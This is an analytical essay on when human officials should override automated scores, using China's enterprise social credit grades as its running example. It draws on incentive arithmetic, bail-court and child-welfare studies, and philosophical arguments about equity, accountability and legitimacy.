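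Most officials are not that selfish. Suppose the official also cares about the harm to the public or to the firm, and so adds a penalty of 10 for any mistake to the personal penalties of 9 and 1. The threshold is then 19 / (19 + 11), or about 63 per cent, and the official with 70 per cent confidence approves the subsidy. The model therefore predicts that some officials facing unequal blame will still depart from the score, and that they will tend to be conscientious or feel secure in their jobs.

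*Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* both cite findings that people who feel accountable for their decisions show less automation bias. They examine a case more thoroughly and take in more information, so they can better estimate p, the probability that the score is wrong. But this does not help much if officials answer only for their overrides. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong override and 1 for wrongly following the score, an official is better off overriding only when p exceeds 0.9. Doubling both penalties leaves that threshold unchanged, while doubling only the penalty for a wrong override raises it to about 0.95. So a manager who wants officials to think for themselves has to hold them responsible for following a bad score as well as for rejecting a good one.

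The formula helps us reason about incentives but doesn't measure them. Nobody can look up Lo and Lf for a Chinese industry bureau, and they will differ between a bureau whose director praises careful exceptions and one that has just been investigated for corruption. Fear of blame can also have a good effect. If an official would like to approve a cousin's firm despite its D grade, the public would want overriding that grade to carry a high personal risk.

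Clause XII of the 2026 plan makes people liable for altering grades without authority. It covers someone who changes a friend's C to a B in the database, but not an official who approves the friend's subsidy despite the C. The translation published by Backer has "unilaterally altering evaluation results", but the Chinese verb, *cuangai*, is closer to "tampering with" or "falsifying".

A lawful correction after a firm's objection or credit repair is not tampering either. An official who follows the procedure and records the evidence should face little risk under clause XII.

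Officials may be unsure which corrections would count as tampering. Take an official in a grading department who receives an objection to a C and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the grade rests on a mistake. An official who fears an accusation of tampering might expect to lose 9 units from a wrong correction but only 1 from leaving a mistaken grade alone, because the plan sets no deadline for handling objections. The official then needs to be 90 per cent sure of a mistake before correcting the grade, and so leaves the C in place. If the department makes clear that nobody gets into trouble over a documented correction made in good faith, the expected loss from a wrong correction might fall to 1 unit and the threshold to 50 per cent, and the official corrects the grade.

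Clause XII also gives officials some reason to correct wrong grades, because it threatens people who carry out evaluations without following the prescribed standards and procedures. An official who knowingly left a wrongly calculated grade in place might be held accountable. How much each threat matters will depend on which kinds of officials the authorities actually punish, and the plan dates only from March 2026.

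### Cities that earn points for using credit data

Superiors may have their own reasons to want officials to use credit records. China's central government scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they run social credit, and participation is compulsory. Chen and Grossklags examined the 2022 indicators. Each month the central authorities rank 36 provincial capitals and other major cities in one group and 261 prefecture-level cities in another. Credit China displays the top 20 of the first group and the top 50 of the second. A score over 80 is very good, and scores above 90 are rare.

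Collecting credit data, and keeping it accurate and secure, is worth 28 of the 100 points, more than any other indicator. Another four indicators are worth 53 points together. They cover lending based on public credit data, the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy firms, the conduct of local government departments and state-owned companies, and the use of credit reports (lists of a firm's public credit records) in administration and public services.

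A mayor whose city ranks just outside the top 50 could gain points by telling every bureau to consult a credit report before it awards a subsidy. An official can comply by opening the report, reading that the firm paid its fine within a week, and approving the application. This could even lead the official to rely less on the grade, because the report shows the records behind it. But if the subsidy goes wrong, the official can no longer say that nobody mentioned the fine. The report is in the file, and the official has to explain why the fine did not matter. A target that rewards only the use of credit reports can therefore expose officials to more blame for wrongly overriding a grade, even if nobody tells them to follow the grades.

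Other parts of the index discourage this. Chen and Grossklags found that the indicators give no particular emphasis to building scoring systems for firms or residents, so a city doesn't earn its points mainly by grading them. Cities also face severe deductions for falsifying material, misusing credit records, or using those records for purposes the central government did not intend. A bureau that refused everyone with a C in the name of social credit might lose its city more points than it earned.

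It is also unclear how much the ranking matters to city leaders. Only the successful cities appear on the website, so a city with a poor score avoids public embarrassment. Chen and Grossklags found no clear system of rewards or sanctions attached to the scores. They mention that the scores might implicitly affect budgets and administrators' careers, but this is conjecture. Chinese officials compete for promotion, and a monthly ranking would be a convenient way to compare them, but that isn't evidence that anyone uses it this way. A mayor whose promotion depended on the ranking would have a strong reason to press the bureaus to use credit reports. Otherwise, the official with the manufacturer's file probably worries more about the next audit than about the city's rank.

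## Whether human review makes decisions more accurate

If the industry bureau gives its officials enough time to read each file and stops blaming them for overrides, they will override the grades more often. This improves the bureau's decisions only if they choose the right grades to override. An official might correct a mistake by approving the manufacturer because of the burst pipe, but might also make one by approving another firm because its director seems sincere.

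### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of scores that are wrong, h the share of those wrong scores that reviewers correct, and f the share of right scores that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers remove more errors than they add. Suppose a bureau grades 1,000 applications, the grade points to the wrong decision in 5 per cent of them, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong grades. They correct 30 of the 50. If they also overturn 4 per cent of the 950 right grades, they add 38 errors, and the error rate rises from 5 to 5.8 per cent. If they overturn only 2 per cent, they add 19 errors, and the rate falls to 3.9 per cent. Reviewers would hardly notice the difference, since they leave at least 96 per cent of the right grades alone in both cases.

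For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, 30 of 68 overrides are right when f is 4 per cent, and 30 of 49 when it is 2 per cent. An official who overturned grades at random would therefore reduce accuracy whenever the score was right more than half the time.

The more accurate the score, the more careful the reviewers have to be.

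| Share of scores that are wrong | Share of right scores that reviewers can overturn before they do more harm than good, if they catch 60% of the wrong ones |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 15% |

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, and they may not be. If each of the 30 mistakes that reviewers correct would have done twice as much harm as each of the 38 they add, the review is worth having even though it raises the error rate.

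### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert forms a judgement from the information, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the information. Meehl had only about twenty comparisons to work with, but the formula nearly always did as well as the expert or better.

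Later research supports Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts, and they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the others, the two methods were about equally accurate. Meehl's later summary, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, was that the expert was more accurate in no more than 5 per cent of the studies.

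One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same file, while an expert may not. People are good at noticing and recording relevant facts, but they tend to combine them badly.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that weighted sums can predict better than experts even when the weights are chosen by intuition. This weakens the objection that tables like Hebei's use hand-picked weights, since such a table might still predict better than an official. But Dawes was writing about predicting a numerical outcome, such as a student's later grades, and Hebei's table does not specify what it predicts.

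The comparison also depends on the evidence available to each side. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state the rule favouring formulas on the condition that the person and the formula use the same evidence. An official who has read about the burst pipe has evidence that the grade lacks. The best test of whether officials use such evidence well comes from American bail courts.

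### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before the trial ends. The city's algorithm is a points table, like Hebei's, but its designers chose the items by checking which ones had predicted misconduct among earlier defendants. It recommends release or detention, and the judge may overrule it for any reason. Judges overruled 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

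Overrides are hard to mark as right or wrong, because a judge may be more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the judge had instead released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

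Angelova and colleagues also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, since someone in jail cannot miss a court date. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone. They compared misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had released every defendant below a given score.

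About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. An estimated 69 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 with the same main findings.

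The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and had no more years of experience. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants unconnected to that case. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

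This is strong evidence against letting people overrule a reasonably good score on a quick impression, but weaker evidence against careful review. The judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. An official who reads a full file and telephones the firm might do better.

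Pressure to follow the algorithm doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

### People and AI in experiments

Experiments in other fields have had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an official does after receiving a grade.

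On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as an official does when approving or refusing a subsidy.

The averages combine very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Governments often adopt a score because they think it outperforms their officials, and that is the situation in which leaving the final decision to a person hurt performance most.

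In one of the experiments, for example, participants worked with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, so e in the condition above was 27 per cent for both tasks. With the hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they spoiled four more of the AI's answers per hundred than they corrected. With the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they corrected 17 more answers per hundred than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

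The pattern is the same for generative AI, the newer kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on it. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

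Neither analysis settles whether human review makes decisions based on government scores more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which most public credit scores resemble. The experiments in both analyses also vary widely, and participants usually can't seek further information, for example by telephoning a hotel when judging a review of it.

### A broken leg and a faulty database

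Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. In his example, an equation uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to give him a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, so anyone who knows about the injury should disregard the prediction.

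The broken-leg example works because the new fact is certain and nearly decisive, while most facts that an official finds in a file are neither. The burst pipe makes the manufacturer's fine a weaker sign of carelessness, but it does not prove that the firm will spend a subsidy well. An official who treats every plausible explanation as decisive will overturn many sound grades, which is roughly what most of the bail judges did.

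Reviewers do better when the score contains a mistake they can see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will later be taken from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later found that a technical fault had fed the tool some wrong information, such as zeros where a family had a history with the authorities. Staff had therefore unknowingly seen wrong scores in real cases.

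The study covers 11,802 reports. Among cases scored between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

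The staff could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were often right where the tool's copy was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the possibility that people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would catch fewer mistakes.

Staff closed 43 per cent of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, but also 34 per cent of all cases with that label. They would have overturned more wrong labels than right ones only if more than about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, which is unlikely because most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. Staff would therefore probably fail the accuracy condition if overturning a correct label always counted as an error, but closing a case can be justified despite a correctly calculated high score, for example if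 a caller has explained that the child had already moved to a safe home. The study compares decisions with the score that the tool should have shown, which is only a rough substitute for what would have happened to the child.

The county's tool seemed to help its staff. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the county introduced it, but the share of investigations that led to a new case for the family rose from 18 to 21 per cent. Nobody tested whether the tool would have done better or worse without the staff.

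*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises a study of how judges in Maryland responded when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The study found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with ones that were too low.

Reviewers may also miss an error that affects everyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* studied American immigration officers, whose software recommended whether to detain people. On June 5, 2017, the software stopped recommending release. If officers had been judging each person independently, they should have overridden it much more often after that, because it now recommended detaining many people it would previously have recommended releasing. But overrides rose only slightly, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, so two layers of human review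 did little to offset the change. Some officers may have taken the change as a new policy they had to follow, so this doesn't prove that they failed to notice it.

### Who gets the benefit of an override

Kentucky's bail judges had already seen risk scores before June 2011, when they also began to receive recommendations for cases below a certain score, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used this change to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the score. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases close to the cut-off. The judges knew no more about these defendants than before, so the way an office presents a score can change how often people depart from it, and therefore change both h and f.

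An earlier paper by Albright found that the racial gap in detention widened after Kentucky adopted its risk assessment tool, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the tool's recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, so black defendants benefited less from lenient recommendations.

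Human review does not always have this effect. In Allegheny County, the share of reports that staff investigated fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children after the county began using the tool. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. The judges who made more accurate decisions also tended to make fairer ones, so a court would not necessarily have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

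People sometimes overrule a score because they want something other than an accurate prediction. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led to longer sentences for high-risk defendants and shorter ones for low-risk defendants, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges' leniency towards young people partly explains this, since youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Judges have long treated young offenders as less blameworthy, and the law lets them consider blame as well as risk, so these overrides look like mistakes only if the sole aim of sentencing is to prevent crime.

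### What would make a credit grade wrong

Researchers can compare a prediction with what happened later, such as whether a released defendant in the bail study came to court. Such outcomes are imperfect measures, because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, and taking a child from home is itself an official's decision. Angelova and colleagues say their method suits decisions with a known and measurable aim, and would work poorly for others, such as sentencing and university admissions.

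"Trustworthiness" is harder still, because nobody has agreed on what a trustworthy firm will later do. Suppose the bureau approves the manufacturer despite its C. A year later, the firm has bought the machines it promised to buy but has also been fined for filing a report late. The official corrected a mistake if the grade was meant to predict whether the firm would use the money properly, but made one if it was meant to predict further penalties. If the grade was meant to measure the firm's good faith, neither the purchase nor the fine shows whether the official was right.

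The bureau could choose an outcome for this one decision, such as whether firms spend their subsidies as agreed. It would then face the same problem as the researchers in the bail court. If officials approved 50 firms with a C and 45 of them spent the money as agreed, this would not show how the refused C firms would have spent it, because officials probably picked the most promising ones. No study of this kind seems to exist for China's enterprise grades.

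Whether a reviewer can help also depends on the kind of mistake.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of record | The file contains another firm's fine | The original penalty decision |
| Of prediction | The file is accurate and the grade suggests a firm will waste the subsidy, but it would use the money well | What the firm does with the money |
| Of classification | An accidental leak counts the same as deliberate dumping | Agreement on what the category is for |

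Human review is most likely to make decisions more accurate when it corrects errors in the records behind a score. An official who changes a score only after seeing a document that proves the mistake will rarely change a correct one, so review can help even when very few scores contain such errors. The fault in Allegheny County was largely of this kind, and staff caught many of its effects without knowing the fault existed.

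Reviewers can do only so much about errors of prediction. Suppose that 80 of 100 firms graded C would waste a subsidy and that nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 20. Refusing all 100 produces 20 errors, and an official who approves some on instinct will probably make more. The official can improve on the grade only with relevant information that the grade leaves out. The bail judges had some information like this, and most still did worse than the algorithm.

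The burst pipe is mainly a problem of classification. The record of the fine is accurate, and the dispute is over how to count it. An accidental leak might reasonably count the same as dumping if the penalty indicator is meant to measure damage to rivers, but not if it is meant to measure honesty. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the pipe and still disagree about the grade. Until someone decides what the indicator is for, e, h and f cannot be measured. The bureau could ask five experienced officials to judge a sample of files, treat the majority view as correct, and count how often its reviewers agreed with it. But if four members of the panel would disregard the manufacturer's fine and one would not, the firm's later conduct would not prove the four right.

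## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a printing firm with eight employees has to file its annual report by June 30. On June 27 a flood ruins its computers and paper accounts. The owner files on July 21, three weeks late. This lowers the firm's grade from B to C, and the industry bureau refuses it a subsidy for a new press. Every record is correct. Suppose too that officials who listen to explanations like hers are no better than the grade at predicting which firms will use a subsidy well. If accuracy were all that mattered, they would have no reason to listen to her.

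Many people would still say that the bureau owes her something. They might want an official to decide every application, or to review the score's recommendation before the bureau sends out a decision. They might also accept a decision by software under better rules, with a right to appeal to a person afterwards. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to a human decision, and several of the arguments for one have to address his objections.

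### The case that the rule did not foresee

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that laws are general while human affairs vary, so even a good law sometimes goes wrong. What he called equity corrects the law in such a case, by deciding as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. The argument runs:

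1. Every general rule sometimes produces a result that defeats its own purpose.
2. A government that applies a rule to someone owes them a result that fits that purpose.
3. Only somebody who may look beyond the rule can see when it has failed.
4. So somebody must have the power to depart from it.

Annual reports have a deadline so that firms disclose their accounts promptly and dishonest firms can't hide theirs. Lowering a firm's score for missing the deadline when its accounts are under floodwater serves neither purpose.

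A related intuition is that showing something to be true of many people like you is different from showing it to be true of you. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from facts about populations. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, thinks the intuition is weaker than it looks. A judge who refuses bail to an unemployed defendant with a drug problem also relies on generalisations about such people, and nobody has tested them. Similarly, an official who believes the printer because she brought photographs of the flood relies on a generalisation about people who bring photographs.

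Chiao's objection works against the idea that humans see individuals as they are while computers see only categories. It is weaker against Aristotle's argument, which is about the purpose of a rule, not the kind of evidence behind a decision. Huq's objection is harder to answer. Lawmakers often list the relevant facts in advance so that other facts won't count, and if the list is too short, Huq would improve it for everyone. For example, the drafters could give every firm in a declared disaster area another sixty days. This would help the printer more reliably than a sympathetic official would, and would also help the shoemaker next door, who didn't think to ask for more time.

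The drafters of a rule that deducts points for late filing cannot list every acceptable excuse, such as the owner being in hospital or the filing website breaking down. They can complete the list only with words like "or other circumstances beyond the firm's control", and then somebody has to decide what those words cover. Aristotle's argument therefore supports an appeal to a person who can make exceptions, or a review beforehand if the loss would be hard to reverse. It does not support having an official process every late filing by hand, because a firm that simply forgot the deadline suffers no injustice when software deducts its points.

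Huq adds that some people want a human decision because they hope for mercy, and that nobody has a right to mercy. This is true, but the printer isn't asking for mercy. Mercy spares people a penalty they deserve, and she says she doesn't deserve hers.

### Reasons that a firm can answer

The American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was weakening two old protections, notice of why the government is acting and a chance to respond. She drew on benefits systems in which programmers had changed the rules by translating them wrongly into code. Applied to a grade, her concern gives this argument:

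1. An authority that refuses someone something because of their conduct owes them its reasons and a chance to answer.
2. They can answer only if the reasons are specific and somebody who can change the result is listening.
3. "Your grade is C" is not specific, and software with a fixed table cannot take in an answer that its designers never anticipated.
4. So a grade cannot be the whole of the decision.

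Software can do part of the job of explaining a decision to the person it affects. It could easily write to the owner of a printing firm, "We deducted points because your report arrived 21 days late." If she replies that the river had flooded her office, a human needs to read her reply.

Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but denies that it justifies a right to human review, because people with false stories will appeal as well as people with true ones, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart. People with money and education will probably appeal more often. Reviewing complaints also takes time away from testing the system as a whole.

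Unequal use of appeals is a serious concern. If the flood delayed 25 firms and only the 10 with an accountant appeal, the other 15 get nothing. The regulator could reduce this unfairness by restoring the points of every firm in the flooded streets after the first successful appeal. Appeals would then help to find faults in the system, as Huq wants audits to do. An audit alone might take two years to show that the table penalises flooded firms, and the printer may have closed by then.

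Huq also points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation. In his view, an algorithm's designers supplied the reasons for its decisions earlier, when they chose its data and aims. This answers the complaint that a score is irrational, but not the printer's complaint, because the drafters had reasons for counting lateness in general and never considered whether it should count after a flood.

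He also argues that an error in a single case does not show that the system wronged anyone, since even criminal trials convict some innocent people. But criminal courts accept that risk only after hearing the defendant. The argument from reasons therefore still holds, but it does not require a human to make the first decision. Software may make it, so long as it gives specific reasons and a person hears any appeal.

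### When the record stands in for the person

Cheung and Chen (2021), in *From Datafication to Data State*, distinguish the "bio-self", the living person, from the "data self", the profile that the state compiles and updates. They fear that the profile will come to determine how authorities treat the person. They studied the social credit system as it developed up to 2020, and they warn that China may become a "data state".

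Cheung and Chen start from the premises that conduct can be judged fairly only in its context and that records lose this context as they pass between authorities. They conclude that an authority which acts on the record alone may punish people for something they did not, in any meaningful sense, do. They give the example of a debtor whom a court has listed as untrustworthy. The label doesn't show whether the debtor was avoiding payment or had no money, just as the printer's C doesn't show whether she was hiding her accounts or drying them out.

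Context matters even more when joint punishment uses a record from one field to penalize someone in an unrelated one. Cheung and Chen describe an agreement between ministries that barred anyone who had lied about being related by blood to their spouse from registering a business for privileged treatment at customs.

Cheung and Chen's argument would be unconvincing as a case against files in general, because every large government works from files and they have often protected people. An official who has only a file can't turn an applicant away because of her accent or clothes. The argument works better against files that leave out the explanation for an offence and are then sent to offices where the offence is irrelevant.

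Having an official decide does little about that if the official sees only the C. Changing the rules on records would help more. The regulator could let the printer attach a short explanation that stays with the record, so that officials can consider it when they decide. It could also keep late filings from authorities that have no use for them.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Another common argument is that a person should decide because only a person can take responsibility:

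1. When a public decision wrongs someone, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. A person can answer for a decision, and a score cannot.
3. So a person should make the decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can be responsible for things they didn't do themselves. A chief engineer is responsible for a bridge without having poured the concrete. The argument shows only that somebody must be responsible for the score's effects.

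Putting a person at the end of the process can even make responsibility harder to assign. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish compares this person, who shields the system and its builders from blame, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside.

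The clerk who signs the printer's refusal could end up in this position. He had a few minutes to decide, a C rating on his screen and no information about the flood. If a newspaper takes up the story, the bureau can discipline him and announce that it has dealt with the problem. The people who decided that a late report loses the same points whatever the cause keep their jobs, and their scoring table stays in use.

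Giving the clerk real power would make it fair to blame him, but only for the part of the decision he controls. If he has read the printer's letter, has the authority to approve her application and refuses it anyway, he should have to explain why. The drafters of the table should still answer for ignoring the causes of lateness, and the market regulator for the accuracy of the filing date. The argument therefore supports naming an office that is responsible for the rules, and it supports a human reviewer only if that reviewer can change the result. Having a reviewer sign without that power is worse than having no signature, because it leads the public to blame the wrong person.

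### Whether people can understand how they are governed

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that algorithms can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning the government's right to exercise authority over people's lives. He starts from an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes make a decision legitimate, and some group is better at reaching them, that group should have the power. Danaher applies the same reasoning to algorithms, except that nobody may be able to follow how they reach their results. He thinks legitimacy depends partly on outcomes and partly on procedure. Someone who cared only about outcomes, he points out, might have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts.

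Chomanski (2022) sets out the core of the argument in steps, which come down to this:

1. Government by algorithm relies on procedures that are opaque.
2. People cannot understand an opaque procedure or take an informed part in it.
3. Without understanding and informed participation, a government's decisions are not legitimate.
4. So government by algorithm undermines legitimacy.

Chomanski finds the third step too strong, because few people understand everything their government does. He replaces it with the claim that not understanding a decision is a reason to think it less legitimate. The government then has to justify using the algorithm, but it may succeed.

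The first step also fits some scores better than others. Danaher is mainly concerned with data mining, in which computers search large datasets for patterns. Hangzhou's secret score for residents may be close to this, but anyone could check a firm's result against Hebei's table by simple addition. Human minds are not transparent either. Chomanski imagines a queen who is swayed by things unrelated to the evidence when she judges a criminal case. Huq suggests that an ordinary defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.

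Publishing a table doesn't guarantee that people can use it, however. In another of Chomanski's examples, a city invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. The printer is in a similar position if she has to compare the provincial table, the market regulator's rules and her industry's evaluation to find out why she got a C, all while shovelling mud. A large company would pay somebody to do this. Chomanski argues that understanding algorithms is hardest for people who are already disadvantaged, who are often the ones most affected.

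The argument from legitimacy mainly supports rules that ordinary people can understand and have had some say in. It doesn't support letting an official decide by unexplained instinct, because that would only replace one opaque procedure with another.

### Doing good for points

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when people with rich and varied values come to care instead about a simple measure of them. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps. Applied to civic virtue, the argument is:

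1. Being a good citizen includes much that nobody can count, such as noticing when a neighbour needs help.
2. A score rewards the part that officials can count.
3. People who live with a score may start to treat that part as the whole.
4. So a score can make people worse citizens even while it increases the conduct it rewards.

In the week of the flood, the printer's employees might spend two days carrying their elderly neighbours' furniture upstairs. Under Hebei's draft, the firm could earn points by reporting this as volunteering. An owner who had grown used to thinking about points might choose whatever help was easiest to document.

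There is little evidence of value capture from China. Cheung and Chen report that a city in Shandong linked its credit system to a phone app for ideological training. People who read the assigned material and did well in quizzes could get cheaper loans, and the app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020. Cheung and Chen see this as a sign that people were trying to improve their credit profiles. But somebody who clicks through a quiz to get a cheaper loan has kept her own values and is exploiting the system. To show value capture, a researcher would have to find that people had stopped caring about things that earned no points.

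Value capture seems a greater danger with scores for residents than with most other rewards, though how much greater is unknown. Officials present a trustworthiness score as something very close to a measure of character, whereas nobody regards a tax deduction that way. A more general objection to this concern is that governments have always rewarded good conduct with medals and tax deductions, yet generosity has survived, and some help would never have happened without the reward.

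Human review would hardly help here. If an official awarded points for kindness at her own discretion, people would make a show of kindness in front of her. Changing the weights whenever people learned to exploit them would create what Cheung and Chen describe as a loop, in which people adapt to the categories and the state redraws them. As with Yiwu's points for donations, the more direct solution is to leave such conduct out of the score.

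### Treating like firms alike

So far the score has been the thing that needs defending. But officials treat people unequally too, and this gives the other side its own argument, which also doesn't depend on accuracy:

1. A government should treat like cases alike.
2. Officials with discretion often treat like cases differently.
3. A fixed score treats cases with the same record the same way.
4. So the score should decide.

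In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. It differs from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. Suppose a flood hits two printing firms in the same street. One official approves the first firm's subsidy, and a stricter colleague refuses the second's. The second owner has good reason to be angry, even if neither official is prejudiced and the bureau's average approval rate looks normal.

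Huq gives the large-scale example of US federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, so a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge got the case. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

Consistency is probably the best argument against individual discretion, but somebody must first decide which cases are alike. Hebei's table treats the flooded printer the same as a firm that forgot the deadline, and the printer's complaint is that they are different. Chiao makes this point about courts, which can treat like cases alike only if they have some idea of which features matter. He discusses a drug courier called Shonubi, whom an American court sentenced partly on the average amount of heroin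 that Nigerian couriers carried through the same airport. The court could instead have compared him with couriers who, like him, worked as toll collectors, and it could not choose between these comparisons on grounds of consistency alone.

An official who makes exceptions also has to be consistent. If the bureau excuses one flooded firm, it should excuse the next one too, so it needs to record its reason where other officials can see it. Otherwise the exception is a favour to one firm, even if the official meant well.

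A score that only advises may not bring much consistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI tools that help judges decide about pretrial detention and sentencing, and found that the tools had little or no effect on decisions. To get consistency from a score, a government may have to make it binding, which would prevent officials from making exceptions in individual cases. A binding rule with a published list of exceptions, and an appeal for cases outside the list, keeps some of the consistency.

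Insisting on human judgement can also harm other people. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose which pipes to check, and they found defective ones far less often. The arguments for hearing the printer do not support Flint's decision, because they depend on a person's dignity and ability to explain, and Flint was making decisions about pipes.

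Huq, however, defends machine decisions only where there is plenty of past data and a clear outcome to predict, and considers them inappropriate for decisions with an ethical component. A grade for trustworthiness fits these conditions badly, because it has no agreed outcome to predict and can depend on questions that are partly ethical, such as whether a flood excuses a late report. Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than to a human one, but nobody can calibrate a grade without an agreed outcome.

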